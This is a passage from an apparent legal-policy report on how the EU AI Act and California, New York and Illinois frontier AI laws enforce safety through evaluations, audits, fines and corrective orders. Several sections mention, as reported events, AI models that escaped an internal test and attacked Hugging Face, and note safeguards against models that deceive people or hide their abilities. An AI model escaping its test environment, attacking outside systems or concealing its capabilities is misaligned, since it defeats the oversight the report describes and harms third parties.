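The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It normally chooses them through an open call or from a standing list, but it can appoint members of its scientific panel directly. Under the implementing regulation, it must take into account any ownership, staff or resources that an expert shares with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but an objection leads to the expert's dismissal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. Even then, the Commission can decide to keep the expert.

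Few people outside the companies know how to test frontier models, and many of those who do have worked for developers as evaluators. The regulation tells the Commission to weigh experts' contracts with developers, but such contracts do not automatically disqualify them. The Commission would have very few experts to choose from if it applied this rule strictly, but applying it loosely would raise doubts about their independence.

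#### Models that are not on the market

The Office's power to test a model before release is less clear. Article 92 does not specify when an evaluation must happen, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, developers must notify the Commission once they know that a model will meet the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen during training. This suggests that the Act is meant to allow some supervision before release.

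The dispute matters in practice because the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test. Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the summer's incidents, and the exclusion for pre-market research is one obvious reason for doubt. If the exclusion applies, the EU's strongest inspection power would not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

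A developer that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that ignores questions. If an evaluation reveals a serious problem, the Commission can then request changes to the model or limits on its availability. Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish its findings.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

Because officials may not know which model to look at, *Article 90* of the AI Act lets the scientific panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

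The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. An alert needs the votes of a simple majority of members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy of the panel's rules. If every seat is filled, an expert who spots a danger must persuade 30 others to reach the required 31 votes. This reduces false alarms but could be slow when a model is spreading quickly.

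An alert does not oblige the Office to act. The Commission may use its powers to look into the matter after informing the Board. The panel cannot demand information from a developer directly, but it can ask the Commission to request it on the panel's behalf if the panel can show that it needs the information for its work.

Alerts probably matter most for models that nobody has classified as a systemic risk, such as those trained with less computing power than the threshold. The Office's second ground for an evaluation covers only models already classified this way. An alert can bring an unclassified model to the Commission's attention and give the Commission a reason to classify it.

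### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois has private auditors check developers, and from 2028 every large developer must hire one each year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this duty as a significant step beyond the other state laws.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly barred either party from having a financial interest in the other and barred payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, but no state official approves the auditor. A firm that hopes to be hired again next year still has some reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem, but regulators license and inspect financial auditors.

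The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict notes and copies. The Act covers materials but does not mention access to the model. An auditor could argue that some checks are impossible without running the model, but an EU evaluator would not need to make that argument.

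#### What the auditor judges

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, and file summaries of risks from internal use. Section 10 contains no test of whether a model is safe enough to release.

Section 10's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk brings the auditor closer to examining safety itself. If a company has told the public that its new model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, an auditor checking compliance has to consider whether that statement was misleading, which means looking at the evidence behind it. A cautious auditor might only confirm that the company had a reasonable basis for the claim, since the Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. How far auditors go will probably depend on professional standards that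 hardly exist yet for frontier AI. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't specify which.

The audit does not cover Section 15, on incident reporting, or Section 20, on whistleblowers. Oddly, Illinois requires more of any federal scheme that developers might use in place of the state law. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that such a scheme must include independent audits at least as rigorous as the state's. The statute requires those audits to cover incident reporting as well as risk assessment.

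#### Who sees the report, and what follows

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Illinois General Assembly entitles officials who ask for the report only to a version "with redactions" made by the developer. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the agencies' possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps by subpoena or because a developer volunteered it.

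If an auditor finds that a company skipped two of the biological tests promised in its framework, the Act allows a penalty for failing to comply with the framework. The audit report would give the Attorney General a strong lead, but the Attorney General would still have to prove the failure in court. If the details of the tests are blacked out, the Attorney General would first need to get the full report. The Act does not penalise a bad audit in itself or require the company to accept the auditor's recommendations.

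The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company must hire an auditor every year and publish within 30 days of receiving the report, so a slow audit could delay publication without an obvious breach.

### Other designs for an audit

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual audits from January 2026. The developer would have hired the auditor there too, but a state agency would have issued binding rules for the audits, and the Attorney General could have read the unredacted report. An auditor who knowingly misrepresented something material would have broken the law. The main difference was that auditors would have had to judge the company's safety decisions as well as its paperwork, because the audits would have covered the bill's safety section, which required reasonable care and forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

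New York may also add audits. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate in May, would address several weaknesses in the Illinois law. The verifier would have to identify where a framework needs to be clearer and more detailed, and check whether the developer's redactions are lawful. The verifier would also compare the developer's statements with the verifier's own findings, and publish the summary itself. From 2029, developers could hire only verifiers accredited by New York's new AI office, which could also stop a verifier's staff from moving straight to a job with a developer.

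| | Illinois, from 2028 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | New York bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Developer | Developer, under state audit rules | Developer, from an accredited list after 2028 |
| Subject | Framework, reports and statements | Compliance with safety duties, including limits on release | Compliance with the framework, its clarity, redactions and statements |
| Access for officials | Redacted report | Unredacted report for the Attorney General on request | Unredacted report for the office and the Attorney General on request |

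California added two narrower laws in 2026. SB 813 covers verification organisations that developers can use voluntarily, and AB 1405 covers the registration of AI auditors. Neither lets officials inspect a company without its consent, though a separate proposal in the state would make oversight compulsory. Companies that expect to pass are more likely to volunteer for verification, but a regulator would usually learn more from checking the others.

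### What state agencies can ask

If a developer sends a state a one-paragraph report of a critical safety incident and an official asks which safeguard failed, must the developer answer?

California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to receive and review incident reports, but gives it no power to demand further information, issue subpoenas or inspect a model. Cal OES cannot add these powers by regulation because it has no broad rulemaking authority, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes.

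If the company chooses to answer, SB 53 prohibits it from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, whether on its website or in an email to an official. Silence can therefore be legally safer than a careless reply, even though the law is meant to encourage openness.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its amended form, contains no clause giving the new office in the Department of Financial Services subpoena or inspection powers. Each large developer must name a contact person responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office, but the Act does not require anyone to answer them.

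The office does have rulemaking power. The extra reporting requirements suggested in Section 1429 include information after a critical safety incident and the transmission of frameworks to the office. For instance, the office could require every developer to file a root cause analysis within 60 days of an incident, which would answer the official's question about the failed safeguard.

Such a rule could also be enforceable. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to transmit a "compliant document" that the Act requires. A document required by a regulation under the Act should count, though a developer might contest that. But a rule takes months to adopt, so it suits questions that officials can foresee and is of little use when an official reads a strange report and wants to know more within days.

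The registration rule in New York and Illinois might offer a quicker way to question developers. Both laws require the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by" the agency. Read literally, this would let officials add safety questions to the form. A court might well read it more narrowly, because everything the two laws list for the statement concerns identity, ownership and contacts. The penalty that the agencies themselves can impose for a missing statement is also only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

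The Illinois General Assembly gave its agency no general rulemaking power and no right to question developers about incidents. The agency will depend on the annual audit and whatever information the Attorney General can obtain.

### Attorneys general

The attorneys general of all three states had investigative powers before these laws existed. They can issue subpoenas when they investigate suspected fraud or unfair business practices, and can ask a court to enforce the subpoenas. New York's and Illinois's AI laws expressly leave existing remedies in place.

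These powers let officials obtain a company's emails and test results and question its staff, which makes them stronger in some ways than anything in the frontier AI laws. But an attorney general normally starts from a suspected violation, whereas the AI Office can question a developer just to check whether it complies. A subpoena also mostly produces existing documents and testimony, and would not ordinarily oblige a company to let officials run new experiments on its model.

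California's Attorney General has sued OpenAI, which had allegedly withheld details of some incidents. The state can now use discovery, the pre-trial process in which each party must hand over relevant evidence and answer questions under oath. Discovery could produce far more information than Cal OES can request, but it comes months after the events and may involve long disputes over what is relevant.

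New York's Department of Financial Services also has subpoena powers over the banks and insurers it regulates. The RAISE Act is part of a different body of law and does not mention those powers, so it is unclear whether the AI office could use them against a developer.

### Staff, money and expertise

The AI Office has the most demanding job. In May 2026, Christoph described it as significantly under-resourced, saying that its unit for models with systemic risk was small and that qualified outside evaluators were even scarcer. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He also warned that amendments to the AI Act then under negotiation would give the Office more to supervise, including AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model.

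Mätzler reports that the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. Those channels could help a small staff decide what to investigate. They do not provide people who can run difficult evaluations, so the Office will probably rely on its scientific panel and outside contractors for that work.

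None of the three state laws sets a staffing level or budget for the agency that receives the reports. New York and Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the administrative costs, so their agencies need not compete as hard for general state funds. The New York Act's charge covers "all direct and indirect costs". SB 53 has no such charge, and Cal OES has to do this work alongside its wildfire and earthquake duties.

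New York chose an agency with a record of using its powers. The New York Department of Financial Services reports 54 new or amended regulations and 117 completed enforcement actions since August 2021, with penalties of more than $418 million. DWT expects the department may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity. The department's experience should help the new office write rules and spot evasive filings, but it gives little indication of whether the staff could tell a good test for biological risk from a bad one.

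Illinois's audit partly makes up for the agency's lack of technical staff, because developers pay for the experts. Someone at the agency still has to understand the report, notice what the redactions remove, and persuade the Attorney General that a finding justifies a lawsuit.

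## Penalties for false statements and broken commitments

AI developers can break the rules by failing to report required information, making false statements, violating their own published frameworks, or failing a safety standard set by the state. Similarly, a café owner who must keep a refrigerator log might leave it blank, make up temperatures, skip the weekly cleaning she promised on a notice in the window, or let the refrigerator get warmer than the health code allows.

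California's SB 53 penalizes developers that fail to make required disclosures, make false statements or don't follow their own safety frameworks, but it sets almost no safety standards itself. Article 55 of the EU AI Act does set one, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act has no separate fine for departing from a framework, though a departure could be good evidence that the developer had failed to mitigate a risk.

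### What SB 53 penalises

The penalty clause, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers these wrongs as follows:

| Wrong | Penalty in SB 53 | Express excuse for an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Saying nothing | Yes, for a missing or non-compliant document and for an unreported incident | No |
| Saying something false | Yes, for statements forbidden by section 22757.12(e) | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
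| Breaking one's own framework | Yes | No |
| Failing a state safety standard | No such standard | Not applicable |

This penalty applies only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, so a court can set a lower penalty for a company that filed a report two days late.

Section 22757.12(e) forbids every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from misleading people about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller developer that lied about whether its model could help make a nerve agent would break the law but owe no penalty under that clause. California's Unfair Competition Law, an older statute that covers unlawful and deceptive business practices, might apply instead.

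Pressure for a safety standard set by law has grown since the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. A company that failed to monitor these models would then violate state law, regardless of what its own framework promised. In November the state announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The penalties in SB 53 stay the same until the legislature acts.

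### False statements and honest mistakes

Section 22757.12(e) bars all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks.

The word "misleading" matters because a true statement can mislead. For example, a company might announce that its model refused 98% of requests for help with dangerous pathogens, but leave out that the figure fell to 60% when testers rephrased the requests. The 98% is accurate, but most readers would take it to mean that the model is hard to misuse.

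The ban on false statements covers blog posts and interviews as well as official filings, but it would not cover a false claim about a chatbot's effect on teenagers, because that effect is not a catastrophic risk.

The California Legislature exempted statements made in good faith that were also reasonable under the circumstances. A developer needs both. Three cases show how this could work:

- A company tests its model carefully, finds no meaningful help with biological weapons, and reports this. A year later someone discovers a way to get such help. The exception should protect the company.
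- A chief executive sincerely tells reporters that a model is safe, having never asked for the test results, which were alarming. She spoke in good faith, but the statement was probably unreasonable.
- A company makes a claim that the published evidence supports while its own researchers have private evidence against it. The claim looks reasonable from outside, but anyone at the company who knew of the private evidence could hardly have made it in good faith.

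The last two cases are hard to separate in large companies, because the person who knows about a bad test result is rarely the one who writes the announcement. SB 53 doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. A court would probably ask what the company could easily have found out before it spoke. The Act also doesn't specify who has to prove good faith, though courts generally expect a party that relies on an exception to show that it applies.

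In the EU, Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. Much like California's law, this allows for honest mistakes made despite taking care. The fine applies to what a developer tells the Commission, so a misleading blog post would not by itself lead to one, though it could lead to a penalty in California.

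### How a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty

In August 2025 xAI published a safety framework with an unusually clear rule that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%, above that limit. The company argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

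SB 53 was not yet in force, so critics could do little except complain. A state could perhaps have sued under consumer protection law, but it would have had to show that the broken promise was deceptive or unfair. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to "comply with" their own frameworks. If a company did the same thing today, the Attorney General would only have to prove what the framework promised and that the company did not do it, without showing harm or deception.

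The legislature gave legal force to rules that the companies write themselves. This is practical because the companies know more than the state about testing frontier models and can update their rules faster than a legislature can. But it also gives each company considerable control over what it can be penalized for. Critics object that the law rewards vagueness, since a company that promises "appropriate evaluation" is much less likely to break its commitments than one that promises ten specific tests.

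The earliest public allegation under SB 53 shows why that worry is reasonable. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that this rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it believed the model lacked this autonomy, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

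Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked such autonomy, because the company's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

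A court would have to decide what the document meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also hesitate to penalise anyone under an unclear rule. The good-faith exception covers statements but not breaches of a framework, so a reasonable but mistaken interpretation could excuse OpenAI's public claim of compliance without excusing the breach itself.

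Defenders of SB 53 respond to the objection about vagueness by arguing that a framework that is vague enough may not be a "compliant document", although the Attorney General would have trouble proving that. They add that the false-statement ban applies however little the framework promises, and that honest companies can easily avoid a violation by changing a promise before they break it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made this last point when he called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

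The EU's Code of Practice may offer a better answer. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists "systemic risk" analysis, risk acceptance and risk tiers. The Code uses the same terms and asks signatories for measurable tiers, so OpenAI seems to have written one document for both the EU and California. If so, the Code gave OpenAI a reason to make specific promises, and California law made them enforceable. This only helps while companies want to follow the Code, since others can be as vague as California allows. On the whole, the objection seems right about SB 53 taken alone.

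### The record to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no authority had announced a fine under any of these laws. New York and Illinois could not have imposed one, because their laws were not yet in force. California's penalties had been available for eleven months and the EU's for four.

#### Complaints by watchdogs and experts

The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex led to no announced action. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

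In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, outside experts suggested that OpenAI might have broken another commitment. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, they thought the models might have reached a risk category for which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. Whether OpenAI broke that commitment would depend on how capable the models were, what the policy required at that level, and whether the company continued development anyway.

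The Midas Project made a simpler allegation in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assess each new model in four categories (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and to assign it a tier from one to three in each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 in July, or for GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

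OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as explaining how its practices align with regulatory requirements. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just illustrated. The safety reports did not show which tier OpenAI thought its models belonged in.

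This case looks stronger than the one in February because it depends less on interpretation. OpenAI might still show that it had assigned the tiers internally. It would then have to argue that its framework did not promise to publish them, and that its transparency reports adequately summarised the results, as section 22757.12(c) requires.

Other developers have faced fewer public allegations. Model Republic alleges that users appear to have had access to an unannounced Google model for seven days, while the company pointed to its evaluation of an earlier model. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a new or substantially modified model, so such a case would depend partly on how much the model had changed.

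#### Official investigations and lawsuits

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office was also monitoring more broadly whether AI companies complied with California law. Around the same time, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

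Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint accuses the company of misleading the public and ignoring its own internal policies. These accusations sound much like violations of SB 53, but the legal claims are different. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, summarises them as violations of the Unfair Competition Law and of the state's rules on public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the rights of the general public. Bonta is seeking an injunction and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. He also wants the company to repay money and give up profits gained through unfair competition.

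OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The Attorney General has not explained why he passed over SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, but two reasons seem likely. SB 53's definitions are narrow, and he would have to connect OpenAI's claims about secure testing to catastrophic risk or to a promise in the company's framework. The older law may also allow larger total penalties, even though its penalty per violation is smaller. It takes 400 violations at $2,500 each to reach $1 million, but if a court counted one violation for each of a million customers who saw a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, though a judge could choose a much lower number.

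Other plaintiffs have also relied on general law. Florida sued OpenAI in June, Texas has its own suit, and eight more states sued on 14 October. Vinyas notes that most of these suits focus on deception of ChatGPT users. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), asks for an injunction. They could not have sought the civil penalty in SB 53, because only the Attorney General can recover it.

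Besides sending requests for information, the European Commission has held talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' cyber incidents, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### How large the fines can be

The table shows the maximum penalty for one violation by a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, using the higher rate for repeat violations where a law has one.

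| Law | Maximum penalty | For this developer | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, missing registration | $1,000 a day | $365,000 a year | 0.0018% |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York and Illinois, main penalties | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million | 0.015% |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | $10 million, then $30 million | $30 million | 0.15% |
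| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $150 million, if computing cost $500 million | 0.75% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | 3% |

This company earns $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum equals roughly eleven days of revenue.

New York's agreed amendments cut the original maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Illinois adopted the lower figures. When the governor signed the Illinois law, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said, "One could argue that $3 million is not enough", but called it a beginning, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* (2026).

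SB 1047 would have tied its main penalty to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices, so the fine would have grown with the model even if the company had little revenue. For the cheapest model covered, trained with $100 million of computing, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same as in the first RAISE text. But the penalty would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a skipped test with no consequences would not have triggered it.

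The EU's percentage sets the maximum fine for companies with more than €500 million in turnover, and the fixed sum of €15 million sets it for smaller ones. A startup with €50 million in turnover could in theory be fined 30% of it. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, so few companies should expect the maximum. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply before deciding.

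### Detection and counting

A company tempted to break a rule has reason to care more about the expected cost than the maximum fine. The expected cost is roughly the chance that an authority discovers and proves a violation, multiplied by the number of violations and the fine for each.

Suppose our developer would gain $5 million by skipping a month of promised biological tests and releasing its model earlier. In California, the fine would be at most $1 million if a court counted one violation. The developer would still net at least $4 million even if it were certain to be caught. With a 20% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most $200,000.

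If the fine were the EU's maximum of $600 million, a chance of just under 1% of being fined would be enough to cancel the $5 million gain. With a more realistic fine of $30 million, the chance would have to be about 17%.

The number of violations can matter as much as the maximum penalty for each one. SB 53 allows up to $1 million "per violation" but does not define a violation or treat each day as a separate one. The Attorney General could count OpenAI's missing risk tiers as one failure to follow its framework, three failures (one for each release) or twelve (one for each of four categories in each release). If a court found a breach at all, the maximum total penalty would be $1 million, $3 million or $12 million, depending on the count.

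Counting violations gets harder in New York and Illinois, where later violations carry higher fines. If a court finds twelve violations in a single case, they might all count as "first" violations, for a maximum of $12 million. If only one does, the maximum is $34 million. The EU's ceiling for our developer is far higher than either figure, and it would take 600 fines of $1 million to reach it.

Some of the four wrongs are much easier to detect than others. Anyone can check online whether a framework is missing, and the Midas Project found the missing tiers by reading public safety reports. A skipped internal test or an unreported incident leaves no public trace, so the company's own staff may be the only people who know. SB 53 sets the same $1 million limit whether a violation is easy or hard to detect, although one that is easy to hide needs a larger fine to deter it.

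Whistleblowers could narrow that gap. In California, frontier developers may not punish certain employees who tell the Attorney General about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's law has no such protection, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. Illinois will have both whistleblower rules and, from 2028, annual audits, which should raise the chance that someone notices a skipped test.

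A company may worry less about the fine than about the other consequences of a penalty case. The case can force it to hand over internal emails, and a court's finding that it misled the public would help other plaintiffs with similar claims. A well-known developer might therefore take a $1 million case seriously. A company whose customers do not care about its safety record is less likely to, and it may also be the most inclined to skip the tests.

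## Powers to require corrective measures

A fine makes a developer pay for something it has already done. A corrective power changes what the developer does next.

Suppose a company tells the public that its model refuses to help with dangerous pathogens, but the refusals fail when people rephrase their questions. A fine for the false statement gives the company a reason to stop making it, but the easiest way to do that may be to edit the website and leave the model unchanged. An authority with a corrective power could require the company to fix the safeguard and show that the fix works.

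The European Commission can require such changes without going to court. In the American states, officials have to persuade a judge.

### What Article 93 covers

The European Commission's *Article 93*, in its online edition of the AI Act, lets the Commission request three kinds of measures where "necessary and appropriate":

- Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright, and Article 54 makes developers based outside the EU appoint a representative there.
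- Measures to mitigate risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level.
- Limits on the model's availability, up to withdrawal and recall.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. Under this wording, the Commission can ask a developer to complete its documentation of adversarial testing, which falls under Article 53, but it cannot ask for the testing itself on the same basis. If a developer has neglected its risk assessment, the Commission would have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern before it could request mitigation. It could also fine the developer for breaching Article 55, but a fine would not directly produce a better assessment.

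The Commission might argue for a wider reading, because Recital 164, part of the Act's preamble, describes requests for measures as a way to enforce developers' obligations in general. A developer could reasonably object to that reading, since EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but don't let recitals override them.

In the pathogen case, the AI Office would have to test the filter and then explain why any failures amounted to a systemic risk at EU level. The explanation should be easier to make for a model with millions of European users than for one with a few hundred.

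The third item has no evaluation requirement of its own, so Article 93, read literally, lets the Commission restrict a model without the evaluation it needs before asking for a better filter. The words "necessary and appropriate" should stop the Commission from choosing the harsher measure just to avoid an evaluation.

### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can offer changes to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

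The company with the weak filter might commit to retraining it within 30 days and sending the Office monthly test results for a year. By doing so, it would avoid a finding of infringement and keep control of the engineering. The Commission would get a formal commitment sooner, because the paragraph on commitments does not require a completed evaluation.

The consequences of breaking a commitment are less clear. Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. However, the AI Act does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine. It lists failure to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, and a developer could argue that it had volunteered the measure. The Commission might then have to prove the underlying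 infringement before imposing a fine. Competition law avoids this problem by expressly allowing fines for breaking a binding commitment.

A developer gains little by prolonging a structured dialogue with the Commission, because the invitation to the dialogue restarts the period in which the Commission can impose a fine. That period is normally five years from the conduct in question, and restarts can extend it to ten years at most.

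### Why a "request" has force

A developer can dispute a measure that the European Commission requests, but under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine it for intentionally or negligently failing to carry the measure out. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's other rules.

A fine under Article 101 may not force a very rich developer to change, because the developer could pay it and still refuse. Regulators often use periodic penalty payments, which build up daily or weekly until a company complies. Article 101 mentions such payments when it explains how to set an amount, but it only grants the power to impose fines up to a single ceiling. The greater threat is probably that the Commission would go on to restrict the model in the EU.

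#### The developer's rights

*Article 94*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives AI developers the same rights that companies have when authorities act against their products. *Article 18* (2019) of the EU's market surveillance regulation sets out these rights. The authority must state its exact grounds and explain how the company can challenge the measure. It must also give the company at least 10 working days to respond before acting, unless the matter is too urgent.

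A developer facing a fine gets more time and more information. The implementing regulation gives it at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, limits the answer to 50 pages, and grants it access to the Commission's file. Outside lawyers and experts can usually see the unredacted documents if they keep them confidential.

The Court of Justice of the European Union can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. It can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but it can normally only uphold or annul other decisions. A request from the Commission should also be reviewable, even if the Commission argues that it is not a decision, because EU courts look at an act's legal effects rather than its title, and a request backed by a fine clearly has legal effects. Suing does not normally suspend a decision, so a developer might have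 to rebuild a safeguard while its case is pending, unless the court grants a suspension.

#### Urgent orders

The implementing regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, and the wording does not rule out a narrower order, such as switching off one dangerous feature.

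A developer would probably challenge the first such order in court. The regulation cites two provisions of the Act as its legal basis, one on arrangements for evaluations and one on procedures for fines, and neither mentions interim orders. The Commission would have to persuade the court that the power to issue them is a matter of procedure.

### Orders from a court

New York's amended RAISE Act will let the Attorney General seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" as well as penalties, as Gluck notes. An injunction could order a developer to publish a missing report or run a test it had skipped. A declaratory judgment states what the law requires without ordering anyone to act. It might be particularly useful against vague frameworks. The Attorney General could ask a court to rule that a framework without measurable thresholds does not satisfy the Act, and other developers would know what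 to expect if the court agreed.

A court can only enforce duties that exist, however. New York's law mainly requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If a framework promised ten biological tests and the company ran eight, a judge could order the other two, but probably not an eleventh, no matter how useful it might be. In the EU, the Commission can request mitigation that the developer never promised and, after an evaluation, make the developer improve its safety plan.

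An injunction is harder to ignore than the Commission's request, because a company that disobeys is in contempt of court and the judge can impose fines that grow until it complies. But obtaining a final injunction can take years. A preliminary injunction can come within days or weeks, though the plaintiff usually has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair. Skipping tests on a model about to reach millions of people might meet that standard, but filing a quarterly summary late almost certainly would not.

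#### California and its older laws

The penalty section of California's SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, not an injunction. A court could probably grant an injunction under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows the orders needed to stop any "unlawful" business practice. A violation of another statute can support a claim under that law.

A developer could object that the legislature considered remedies for SB 53 and chose only a penalty. The Attorney General would reply that SB 53 lets only him seek its civil penalty but does not forbid other remedies. He would add that the remedies in the Unfair Competition Law are available in addition to those in other laws unless a statute expressly provides otherwise. The Attorney General's argument seems stronger.

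In the November lawsuit against OpenAI, the Attorney General asks for an injunction and for abatement, a public nuisance remedy in which a court orders the defendant to remove the source of the harm. If the state proved a nuisance or an unfair practice, a judge might require stronger barriers around OpenAI's test environments, even if the company's framework had never promised them. California's older laws may therefore allow courts to order more corrective measures than its frontier AI law does.

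#### Illinois and SB 1047

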